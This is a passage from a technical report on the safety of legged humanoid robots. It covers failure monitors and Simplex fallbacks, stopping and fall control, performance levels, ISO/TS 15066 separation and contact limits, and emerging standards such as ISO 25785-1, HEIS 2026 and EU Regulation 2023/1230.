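| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 360 | 30 | 0.08 |

The last row roughly describes a VLA on unfamiliar tasks, where *SAFE* puts typical success rates at 30% to 60%. Almost every alarm is correct under those conditions. The same detector becomes less useful as the policy improves, because a larger share of its alarms are false. If a robot did 100 tasks a day and failed one in 1,000, the detector would raise five false alarms a day and a true one every 11 days. Staff would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

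The detector would have to flag no more than 0.09% of normal tasks to bring the ratio down to one false alarm per true alarm. In simulation, *RAPT* caught about 72% of faults with false alarms in 0.5% of normal runs, which would still mean about seven false alarms for each true one. These rates are for whole tasks, but a monitor that runs 50 times a second makes 3,000 checks in a one-minute task. For the union bound to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per task, the probability of a false alarm at each check can be no more than about one in 60,000.

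A needless stop delays a robot arm but can make a humanoid fall. If 2% of stops cause an accident, the 50 false alarms per 1,000 tasks cause one accident on average, as many as the failures the detector was supposed to catch.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

In the *Simplex arrangement*, an alarm makes another controller take over. Engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a capable but untrusted controller (here, the learned policy), a simple trusted one (the *fallback*) and a monitor that decides which of them controls the machine. The fallback only needs a simple, verified way to keep the system safe or make it safe again, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), so it doesn't have to be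 able to do the robot's job. The backup filters described earlier work on the same principle, since they simulate the fallback before letting each command through.

This arrangement can guarantee safety only if the monitor switches to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. In the aisle, where the fallback is braking, the robot has to begin its stop 1.03 m from the person, a distance that includes the 0.2 s delay. If the monitor raises the alarm half a second too late, the robot walks another 0.50 m and reaches the person just as it stops. A detector that responds only to clear signs of failure may therefore be accurate but too late to protect the person.

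The untrusted controller can operate freely only within the region where engineers have shown that the fallback works. If they underestimate the size of this region, the robot stops or slows down unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes recalculating the region for current conditions and switching between several trusted controllers to enlarge it.

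The monitor also has to decide when to hand control back. If it does so too early, the robot may keep switching between controllers without making progress. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) gives conditions under which the switching ends and the robot reaches its goal. Roughly, the recovery controller first has to make up for any setback the learned controller caused. The researchers tested this in 24 trials with a 6,000 kg robot on asphalt and soft ground.

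The other requirement for a guarantee is that the monitor and the fallback do not depend on the perception that has failed. If the camera misses a person, a monitor that uses the same image may not switch to the fallback, and a fallback that steers by that image may walk the robot into them.

### Agile But Safe

An early test of this approach on a legged robot shows how shared perception can undermine it. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a four-legged Unitree Go1 two learned policies, an agile policy that runs at up to 3.1 m/s and a recovery policy. A separate network estimates whether the agile policy will reach its goal without a collision. When the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, software searches for a velocity that brings the risk back down while moving the robot towards its goal, and the recovery policy moves the robot at that velocity.

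In 10,000 simulated runs among eight closely spaced obstacles, the robot collided in 21.7% of runs with the agile policy alone and 5.7% with the recovery policy added. The average speed in successful runs dropped only from 2.39 to 2.08 m/s. The success rate hardly changed (77.3% and 79.1%) because most of the avoided collisions became timeouts, which are clearly better than collisions for people nearby.

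The real robot succeeded in nine or ten out of ten runs at each of three test sites. In a dim corridor, it collided once with objects that its perception network had not detected. That network turns depth images into distances along 11 directions in front of the robot. The agile policy, the risk estimate and the search for a safe velocity all use these distances, so none of them could compensate for the missing objects.

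*Agile But Safe* has the structure of a Simplex arrangement but lacks its guarantee, because the recovery policy is a learned network that nobody has verified. The risk estimate was also trained only with stationary obstacles. The paper warns that the robot may collide with anything that moves faster than the recovery policy can.

### Can the fallback still succeed?

*Agile But Safe* uses a risk estimate to predict whether the agile policy will fail. A Simplex guarantee requires predicting whether the fallback would succeed, as two humanoid studies from 2026 do.

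*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, a neural network trained to predict whether a robot's fallback would fail. In the task studied, a G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. The fallback moved the robot into an upright stance with its arms in a default position, without taking the surroundings into account. To get training data, the researchers recorded states during the task, started the fallback from each one in simulation and noted whether the robot fell or hit something. The fallback would have failed in about 35% of the states sampled evenly from real runs, even though the task itself was going normally. The monitor's risk estimates were highest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

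On five new runs of the real robot, with outcomes again determined in simulation, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states but wrongly rated 30.0% of the safe ones as unsafe.

With a stricter threshold, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that a rate above 99% satisfies safety integrity level 2, a grade from functional safety standards. But the 99.4% was measured on simulated states from one task, and the grade also has to cover failures of the monitor's sensors and computer.

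The monitor can also encounter conditions unlike those in its training. When the researchers increased the simulated friction, it detected only 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%. The feet slipped less, so braking was more likely to tip the robot over. *Knowing Their Limits*, a CMU Robotics Institute article on the project, also lists nearby people, slippery ground and a held object as reasons returning to a neutral position could be risky.

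Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, used a balancing policy as the fallback for a walking G1. Their monitor estimates whether this policy can bring the robot back to a stable upright position within three seconds. It switches to the fallback when recovery looks doubtful or when the state is unlike its training data. The researchers added more unusual states to that data by training another policy to push the simulated robot towards them.

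They simulated 4,096 walks for each range of push durations, using a normal walking policy and one degraded by noise and sensor failures.

| Walking policy | Pushes | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Runs with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | up to 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | none | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | up to 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

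The monitor never interrupted undisturbed normal walking. With the normal policy, it predicted every fall, but 8.9% of runs with the longest pushes still ended in a fall, so a correct alarm was often not enough to prevent one. In those runs, an average of 0.58 s passed between a high-confidence prediction of failure and the trunk hitting the ground. Feng and colleagues suggest using this time to reduce the harm from the fall. They showed the system on a real G1 but report no success rates on that robot.

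### Can a detector catch everything new?

Suppose someone has just mopped part of the warehouse floor, but it looks dry in the camera image. A detector that uses only this image gives the wet floor the same score as a dry one, so no threshold can separate them. More generally, any detector that does not always raise an alarm lets some inputs pass, and a new danger may produce exactly those inputs, so no useful detector is guaranteed to catch every danger.

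Engineers can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate from thousands of normal runs, but even with more data they can't estimate its detection rate for unanticipated events, because they have no representative sample of them. They can measure detection rates for known disturbances, as Munn and colleagues did with pushes and motor failures, but those results don't extend to unknown ones.

A safety filter can limit physical quantities such as distance and speed whether or not the policy was prepared for the situation, so a robot doesn't need to recognise everything new to avoid hurting people. Wilkinson and colleagues make this argument for their robot arm filter. They point out that learned safety measures depend on the accuracy of the learned model, and so give no independent geometric guarantee for new arrangements of objects. Their filter applies the same distance rule to every obstacle,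 whether or not it has been identified.

This is a good answer for collisions, but it makes safety depend on the sensors instead of the policy. In the aisle, the rule to keep 1.18 m away works for a person in a Father Christmas costume as long as the lidar measures the distance correctly. A glass door or a dirty lens can make that measurement wrong. Monitors are still useful for the narrower task of checking whether the data are recent and whether the lidar and camera agree, though they will miss errors that both sensors share.

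The filter also covers only the quantities its designers chose. A distance rule won't stop a robot from handing someone a knife blade-first, or from pulling out the box that supports the rest of a stack.

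## What can a humanoid do when it must stop?

When a safety filter finds no permissible command or a monitor raises an alarm, the robot has to abandon its task. This protects people only if the robot ends up in a *safe state*, a condition that it can reach and hold and that poses an acceptably low risk. A robot in mid-stride and far from anyone may be inside the safe set but not in a safe state, because it can't hold that position.

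### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What the machine does | What happens to a standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cuts motor power at once | it falls |
| 1 | comes to a controlled stop, then cuts power | it falls after stopping, unless it has reached a pose that needs no power |
| 2 | comes to a controlled stop and keeps the power on | it can go on balancing, but a fault can still move it |

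A humanoid's knees and ankles carry its weight only while their motors produce torque, so its legs fold when they lose power. Brakes in the joints would prevent this, but a robot locked in one pose on two small feet would stay up only if its centre of mass was above its feet and nobody bumped into it. The IEEE (2025) study group behind Prather and Keller's report therefore tells engineers to assume that a locked pose is unstable. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by an industry supplier, warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

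A category 2 stop avoids the fall, but an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Most safety standards also require that a stop not introduce new hazards. The IEEE group notes that a moving humanoid may have to recoil or shift parts of its body before it can stand still, and these movements can also be hazardous.

### Where the foot has to go

Whether a robot can still stop without falling depends on its *capture point*, the point on the floor where it has to support itself to come to rest:

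capture point = x + v/√(g/z).

Here x is the position of the centre of mass, v its horizontal speed, z its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. The square root is the ω from the first section. For a 40 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.66 m, ω is 3.86 per second, close to the value for the Unitree G1.

A push of 100 newtons for 0.2 s gives this robot a speed of 0.5 m/s, which puts the capture point 0.5/3.86 = 0.13 m ahead of the centre of mass. If the front edge of the foot is 7 cm ahead, as in the earlier braking example, the capture point is 6 cm beyond the toes, and the robot must take a step to avoid falling.

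The robot also has to step quickly, because as long as it presses on its toes, the distance from the toes to the capture point doubles every 0.18 s. A foot that lands after 0.2 s must reach 0.20 m ahead, and one that lands after 0.4 s must reach 0.35 m. After 0.6 s, the foot must reach almost 0.7 m, which is probably too far for a robot of this size.

By the same formula, a robot walking at 1.0 m/s has a capture point 0.26 m ahead of its centre of mass, so it can't freeze in place and needs at least one more step to stop.

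The IEEE group lists the capture point among the measures that future standards could use. But it notes that such measures describe only the present moment, and that judging a planned movement requires a prediction. The capture point formula also assumes a flat floor and a constant body height.

### How hard and how soon does it land?

The energy of a fall is roughly mass × g × height of the centre of mass. For the 40 kg robot, this is 40 × 9.81 × 0.66, or about 260 joules. The true figure is slightly lower because the robot's centre of mass is still above the floor when it is lying down. By comparison, in a test for motorcycle protectors, a 5 kg weight dropped from 1 m releases 49 joules.

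Larger robots release much more energy when they fall. The average model in Prather and Keller's count weighs 66 kg and would release about 580 joules, assuming its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, says that larger humanoids now approach 200 pounds (91 kg). A robot of that weight would release about 800 joules if its centre of mass were at the same height.

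A falling humanoid leaves little time to react. According to *Direction-changing fall control of humanoid robots* (Goswami, Yun and colleagues, 2014), a full-size humanoid takes about 800 to 900 ms to fall after a mild push, and often less after a stronger one. The robot needs part of this time to recognise the fall. If it recognised the fall 0.4 s before impact and immediately warned a bystander walking at 1.6 m/s, the bystander could cover only 0.64 m, less than half the height of the average humanoid.

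### Four candidates for a safe state

The table compares a humanoid's options when it must stop. The times are rough estimates for a robot walking at 1.0 m/s on a flat floor.

| Safe state | Time needed | Space needed | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | about 0.9 s, including the 0.2 s delay | 0.53 m to stop | power, balance sensors, both legs |
| Sitting or kneeling | a second or more after stopping | flat floor for the knees or seat | the same until the robot is down, then nothing |
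| Stepping away | about half a second per step | free floor in that direction | the same as for standing, and perception of the free floor |
| Falling in a chosen direction | less than 0.9 s | free floor as long as the robot is tall | power, most joints, early detection, the positions of people |

On a flat floor, kneeling looks like the best option because the robot can switch off its motors once it is down. On stairs, there may be no room for its knees. To step back, the robot must find the step behind it, and a fall may carry it to the bottom of the stairs. Standing still with its feet on two different steps may be the best option left, but the robot needs power for as long as it stands there.

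If the 40 kg robot holds a 10 kg box 35 cm ahead of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves 7 cm forwards, to the edge of the toes. The robot has to lean back to compensate, so it may topple backwards if the box slips. It also can't brace itself with its hands while holding the box.

If a leg motor fails, the robot may be unable to stand, kneel or step, and can then only try to control how it falls. If the whole power supply fails, it can't control the fall, and only design features such as its weight and padding can still protect anyone.

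No single response therefore works in every situation. Even returning to an upright stance would often have failed in the conveyor task described earlier. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends choosing random points during a robot's task to withdraw its permission to act, then comparing its behaviour with an approved exit plan. Such a test would show whether the robot can also stop halfway through a lift.

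The distance a robot keeps from people must also account for a possible fall. As an illustration rather than a recommendation, the IEEE group describes a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its current speed. If someone enters the zone, the robot takes a nearly motionless stance from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power.

In the aisle, the robot stops at least 0.5 m from the person. A humanoid of average height, 1.63 m, could still hit them if it fell forwards after stopping. If the 0.5 m gap is increased to the robot's height, the robot must start braking 2.31 m from the person instead of 1.18 m. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, stays at least three metres from walking humanoids, according to *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*.

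### The controlled stop on Agility's Digit

In March 2025, the American manufacturer Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. The company also added an emergency stop button, a safety controller and a communication protocol for safety signals. The safety controller is a separate computer whose functions meet performance level d, which allows an average of one dangerous failure every one to ten million hours.

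During the stop, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling over, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. This solves the main problem with category 0 as long as the balance controller works. But performance level d does not give the probability that Digit stays upright when the stop begins in mid-stride or after a hard push. The announcement also doesn't describe the pose in which Digit can do without power. (Its successor, Digit 5, kneels when a person appears, as the next section describes.)

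Even with the new functions, Digit still had to stay inside defined work zones in July 2025 rather than work freely among people, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025).

### Predicting a fall and softening it

The survey *Physical AI* advises designers to assume that a humanoid may fall. The robot has to recognise when it can no longer recover, and should then switch to a validated controller that reduces the impact of the fall.

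In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict the G1's falls from its tilt, rotation and joint readings. They trained it on 81,920 simulated walks with pushes, slips, trips, delays and faulty sensor readings. Because nobody can say exactly when a fall becomes unavoidable, they labelled the first two thirds of each fall as safe and only the last moments before impact as falling, and left out the time in between. Labelling a longer final period as falling gave earlier warnings but more false alarms.

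| Final period labelled as falling | Warning before impact | Stable states classified as falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.29 s | 0.04% |
| 0.2 s | 0.41 s | 0.06% |
| 0.4 s | 0.70 s | 0.16% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.06% could be too high, because the network makes 180,000 checks an hour and would wrongly report a fall 108 times an hour at that rate. Undisturbed walking should cause far fewer errors than the simulated disturbances did, but any false alarm could make the robot drop to the floor needlessly. On the real robot, gentle pushes caused no false alarms, though the researchers don't say how many pushes they tried.

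After an alarm, a second policy controls the fall. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force averaged 1,279 newtons, compared with 4,036 when the walking policy kept running and 3,138 when the motors only damped the joints' movement. The researchers also pushed a real G1 robot, let it step off a 30 cm platform and tripped it at 3 m/s. They measured a peak impulse of 286 newton-seconds, 22% less than with damping alone.

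Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways for a simulated G1 to fall, including falls after a leg motor had failed. Limp joints, as after a power cut, gave the worst results on all three measures: contact force, the kinetic energy of the body parts and impacts at the joints' end stops. The ordinary walking policy produced higher contact forces than holding a fixed pose, so trying to keep walking during a fall can make the landing worse.

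The trained policy bends the arms into triangular braces and spreads the legs. It also worked on a real G1 that a researcher pushed over while the robot was walking in place. The researchers switched to this policy at the moment of the push, so the demonstration did not test whether the robot could detect the fall by itself.

*SafeFall* works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a depth camera, so that the policy can choose where the robot supports itself on stairs and rough ground. In simulation, the robot got up and stayed up after 90.5% of falls, compared with 71.2% for a version without the camera.

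On a real G1, the policy took over only after the robot had tilted by 20°. When the robot fell diagonally towards stairs, the version with the camera more often recovered without dangerous upper-body contact. Each setting had only five trials, so the evidence for any one kind of fall is weak.

### Does this protect the robot or the bystander?

These policies mainly protect the robot. In *SafeFall*, the training penalty weights contact with the head or hands at 1,000 and contact with the torso at 0.5, based on repair costs and how much the robot needs each part. No term represents a person. In sideways falls, the policy learned to turn the robot so that it lands on its rigid torso, which spares the cameras but could be the worst outcome for someone underneath.

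The other two policies have similar gaps. Spread legs cover more floor, and Shi and colleagues leave awareness of nearby objects to future work. Azulay and colleagues' policy can detect nearby surfaces, but it trained on terrain without people, so it could not learn to treat a person differently from a step.

Older research gives priority to protecting people. According to Lee and Goswami (2013), a falling robot should first avoid hitting any person or object within reach, and should try to limit damage to itself only in open space. Goswami and colleagues showed how a robot might avoid a collision by changing the direction of its fall. A falling robot tips over one edge of the area between and under its feet, so a quick step that moves this edge also changes the direction of the fall. Moving the arms and trunk can change it a little more.

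The tests used a NAO, a small table-top humanoid, with dolls in three of the four 45° sectors in front of it. In four trials with the same push from behind but different arrangements of the dolls, the robot fell into the empty sector each time. The method needs motor power and the position of everyone around the robot. In a crowd, there may be no empty sector.

A heavy humanoid may not manage this as well as a table-top robot. The IEEE group suggests a test in which engineers disturb a robot during its usual tasks and check that it falls in the direction they specified beforehand.

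### Is stability the first concern?

The IEEE study group on humanoids considers stability the main safety problem, according to *Why humanoid robots need their own safety rules* (MIT Technology Review, June 2025). Its leader, Prather, also ranks stability first in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. The group argues that every other safety function depends on stability, because a robot that detects a person perfectly still needs a way to stop. It adds that engineers can reduce the risk of a fall but can't eliminate it.

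The few known injuries don't yet support this ranking. In two of the three Chinese cases described in the first section, a robot kicked a child, and neither account mentions a loss of balance. But those robots were performing at shows, and falls could become a larger share of the risk in warehouses, where heavier robots would work near people all day.

Some manufacturers avoid the problem by using wheels. The news site Stacker gives Locus Origin and Kachaka as examples and notes that they are less versatile than Digit. A wheeled robot with a wide enough base stays upright without power, so even a category 0 stop can leave it in a safe state.

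Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robots* argues for legs. Warehouse robots have to fit into narrow aisles, carry 25 kg and lift objects from the floor to above head height, which the paper says requires active balance. For example, a 60 kg wheeled robot with a base 0.5 m long and its centre of mass at 0.7 m can brake at 3.5 m/s² before it starts to tip. If it holds 25 kg at a height of 1.8 m, half a metre in front of its centre, the limit drops to about 1 m/s². A longer or heavier base would help, but a longer one takes up space in the aisle and a heavier one makes a collision worse. Wheels also can't climb ordinary stairs.

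Another option is to build smaller robots. Halving every dimension of a robot reduces its mass to an eighth and the energy of its fall to a sixteenth, but the robot then can't reach high shelves.

Padding does not require a smaller robot, and it still works when the power fails. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including staff of the Chinese manufacturer EngineAI, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use but stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from 1 m, a 12 mm layer reduced the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. The padded robot survived more than 30 hard falls, including some after a power cut, whereas the robot without padding broke after one or two.

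The researchers also measured the pressure the robot exerts on what it hits. When it fell on its torso, padding reduced the highest pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. When its arm struck a punching bag, padding reduced the highest pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. Both results suggest less harm to a bystander, but it isn't clear whether 8 megapascals is low enough. According to the IEEE group, the existing contact limits apply to fixed robot arms, and nobody knows what limits would suit humanoids. Even with padding, if all 42 kg of the robot came to rest on someone, it would press down with about 410 newtons until it got up or somebody lifted it off.

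## What do certified safety functions and current standards promise?

A safe stopping method protects people only if it works whenever they need it, including when a cable breaks or a processor crashes. Machine builders have long addressed this by identifying the few functions that protect people, building them from separate parts and calculating how often those parts fail. Other rules specify how far from a person a machine must stop, or how hard it may touch them.

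### What performance level d means

To choose a performance level under ISO 13849-1, engineers consider how serious the injury could be, how often people are near the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. A humanoid that walks into someone can injure them seriously. Its stop function needs level d if people are often near it but can usually step aside, and level e if they can't.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in |
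|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

A dangerous failure is one that would keep the safety function from working when needed. A fault that only stops the machine unnecessarily counts as safe, even for a humanoid that may fall as a result.

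A million hours is 114 years of non-stop operation, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts and how those parts work together. For level d, they typically use two channels, so that a single fault can't disable the function, and add automatic checks that find most faults before a second one occurs. They also need at least 65 out of 100 points for measures against common-cause failures, such as separating the two channels' cables.

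The rate for the whole function is roughly the sum of the rates of its parts. Suppose the sensor fails dangerously 3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ times and the switch that cuts motor power 2 × 10⁻⁷ times. The sum is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is level d. But a humanoid also needs its balance controller to stop without falling. If that controller fails to do so once in 100,000 hours, the sum rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the function drops to level a.

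Engineers can avoid this by defining the function more narrowly, for example as "command a stop, then cut the power after three seconds". Such a function can keep its level d even if the robot falls over during those three seconds. A buyer therefore needs to know exactly what the rated function does as well as its level.

### A detector can miss people without failing

Performance levels deal with faults. The calculated failure rate covers parts that break, and the standard's rules for software development are meant to prevent programming errors. A person detector can run exactly as its developers built it and still mistake someone crouching for a box. The failure rate does not count such a mistake, because no part has broken.

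Suppose a detector misses one person in 1,000, and the robot meets ten people an hour. It then misses someone every 100 hours on average, or 10⁻² times per hour. That is 10,000 times the upper limit for level d, even if the computer and its wiring meet level e. Most misses would not injure anyone, because people usually keep out of the way. But if every miss counted as a dangerous failure, the detector could miss no more than one person in ten million to meet level d.

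Conventional safety sensors largely avoid this problem because they don't have to recognise people. A light curtain reacts to anything that blocks its beams. A safety laser scanner has to detect test objects of a stated size, including dark ones that reflect only 1.8% of the light. Engineers can check both in a laboratory. Nobody has an equivalent test object for a neural network that detects people in camera images, because a person can appear in an image in more ways than anyone could list.

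The robot arm study by Thumm and colleagues, described earlier, did include perception errors in its failure rate. That rate was just within level d, but only under the study's narrow test conditions.

### How far away must the robot start to stop?

If a robot works near people without touching them, engineers use *speed and separation monitoring*. The robot has to slow down or stop before the distance to a person falls below a minimum S. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

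S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ.

The table applies it to the robot in the aisle, which walks at 1.0 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it.

| Term | Meaning | In the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) | distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.20 + 0.67) = 1.39 m |
| vᵣTᵣ | distance the robot walks before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.20 = 0.20 m |
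| B | braking distance | 0.33 m |
| Zₕ | largest error in the person's position | 0.15 m |
| Zᵣ | largest error in the robot's own position | 0 m (assumed) |
| Total without C | | 2.07 m |

The remaining term, C, allows for a hand or arm that reaches towards the robot before the sensor detects it. Its size depends on the sensor. For a scanner that monitors a flat area parallel to the floor, the 2010 edition of the standard ISO 13855 (since revised) gives 1.2 m minus 0.4 times the height of that area, but never less than 0.85 m. At a height of 0.2 m, C is 1.12 m and the total is 3.19 m.

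The person's walking accounts for most of the 2.07 m, because they keep approaching until the robot has stopped. Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s reduces the sum without C to 1.19 m, and slowing it to 0.3 m/s reduces it to 0.88 m. A humanoid that often meets people in narrow aisles would have to spend much of its time walking slowly or standing still.

The calculation is very similar to the one for the safety filter margins in earlier sections, and it depends on the same assumptions. Replacing C with 1.63 m, which is enough room for an average humanoid to fall, would give a distance of 3.70 m.

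### How hard may a robot touch someone?

If a task involves contact, such as handing over a tool, engineers limit the force and pressure of the contact instead. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for twelve body regions. The values below apply to quasi-static contact, such as crushing.

| Body region | Force | Pressure (range within the region) |
|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110 to 130 N/cm² |
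| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Neck | 150 N | 140 to 210 N/cm² |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 160 to 210 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 120 to 170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Pelvis | 180 N | 210 N/cm² |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 190 to 220 N/cm² |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 180 to 190 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190 to 300 N/cm² |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 220 to 250 N/cm² |
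| Lower leg | 130 N | 210 to 220 N/cm² |

The limits are twice as high for transient contact (a brief impact), except at the head, where the specification permits no such impact. The pressure limits come from a study in which researchers pressed on 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt, so they represent the onset of pain rather than injury. Little can be inferred from them about children or frail people.

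A robot can't always measure the force of an impact in time, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. The specification treats the body region as a mass on a spring. On impact, the energy of the relative movement compresses the spring:

½μv² = F²/(2k), which gives v = F/√(μk).

Here F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body region and v is the highest permitted speed between robot and person. The effective mass μ combines the mass of the body region, m_H, with that of the robot, m_R:

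1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

For a robot arm, m_R is half the mass of its moving parts plus the load it carries.

Suppose a humanoid stands still and its arm strikes a person's chest. The arm weighs 6 kg and holds a 2 kg tool, so m_R is 3 + 2 = 5 kg. For the chest, the specification gives a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. The effective mass is then 4.4 kg. With a transient limit of 280 N, the highest permitted speed is

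280/√(4.4 × 25,000) ≈ 0.84 m/s.

The contact must also stay within the pressure limit, which is 240 N/cm² for the breastbone. A force of 280 N over 1 cm² would exceed that, so the tool can't have sharp corners.

If the robot walks into the person instead, its whole body is moving. For an average humanoid of 66 kg, μ rises to 25 kg and the permitted speed drops to 0.35 m/s. At 1.0 m/s, the formula gives a force of about 790 N, almost three times the limit.

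In the padding tests from the previous section, the padded arm produced up to 8.0 megapascals, or 800 N/cm². That exceeds the highest transient limit for any body region, which is 600 N/cm² for a fingertip. The comparison is rough because the tests used a punching bag rather than a person.

None of this covers a robot that falls. At the 280 N limit, the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules, while an average humanoid releases about 580 joules when it falls, roughly 370 times as much. Engineers can't limit the speed of a fall as they can the speed of an arm. The robot may also pin the person against the floor, where they can't recoil, in which case the lower quasi-static limits apply. The quasi-static limit for the chest is 140 N, the weight of about 14 kg, which is less than a quarter of the average humanoid's weight.

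### Which standard covers a humanoid?

No finished international standard covers a walking humanoid as a whole. Part 1 of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the company that installs it. The 2025 edition incorporated the rules from ISO/TS 15066, made the requirements for safety functions more explicit, and added cybersecurity, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

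The new edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, as Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* explains. A robot that is safe handing over foam blocks may not be safe handing over knives, so engineers have to assess each use. The standard can help with a humanoid's arms, but it was written for fixed arms and does not cover falls.

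Outside industry, the closest standard is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots such as mobile servants, robots that carry people and devices that assist their movement. Robot Today notes that the standard was not designed for two-legged walking or for AI that makes its own decisions.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap for industry. It covers robots "with actively controlled stability", which could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft open for consultation. National bodies still have to comment and vote on a later draft before ISO can publish it. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier with a seat on the working group, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025. That points to publication in mid-2028, so Robot Today's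 estimate of 2026 or 2027 looks too optimistic.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would therefore not cover the three shows in China where humanoids hit spectators, nor would it cover a hospital ward or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator, and it leaves out the special hazards of freezer areas in warehouses. A planned second part will cover installing these robots for particular uses, as ISO 10218-2 does for arms.

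In the meantime, American manufacturers can use TR R15.108, a technical report on the hazards of legged and balancing robots. Robot Today describes it as a bridge to the ISO standard. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements.

### New rules in China, Europe and the United States

China's industry ministry presented a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, known as HEIS 2026, on 28 February 2026. According to Robot Today, more than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped to develop it. Its six parts cover:

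- basic terms and a five-level scale for a robot's intelligence;
- AI models, including VLAs, and their training data;
- limbs and components, such as motors, hands and touch sensors;
- complete robots, including their stability and the time between failures;
- safety and ethics, including priority for people in public spaces;
- applications, from factories to care for the elderly.

A standard system is a framework for many individual standards, so a robot can't pass it as a single test. Robot Today describes the system's main idea as certifying the robot's intelligence, whereas American standards focus on the place and the task. The robot would keep its intelligence grade at every site. But a high grade doesn't show how often the robot's stop function fails or how far the robot can fall, and an American company that installs it would still have to assess the risks on site.

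In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can usually declare for themselves that a machine meets the requirements, but for a short list of products they must involve a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system.

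The regulation thus allows machine learning in safety functions but requires an outside assessment. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that stops learning before sale, as most person detectors do. A narrow reading would let their manufacturers avoid the mandatory assessment on this ground, although the main risk, that the network fails to recognise a person, is the same whether or not it keeps learning.

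A European version of ISO 25785-1 could later make compliance easier. Work on it began in January 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project page of DIN, the German standards institute. If the European Commission then officially lists the standard, authorities will presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

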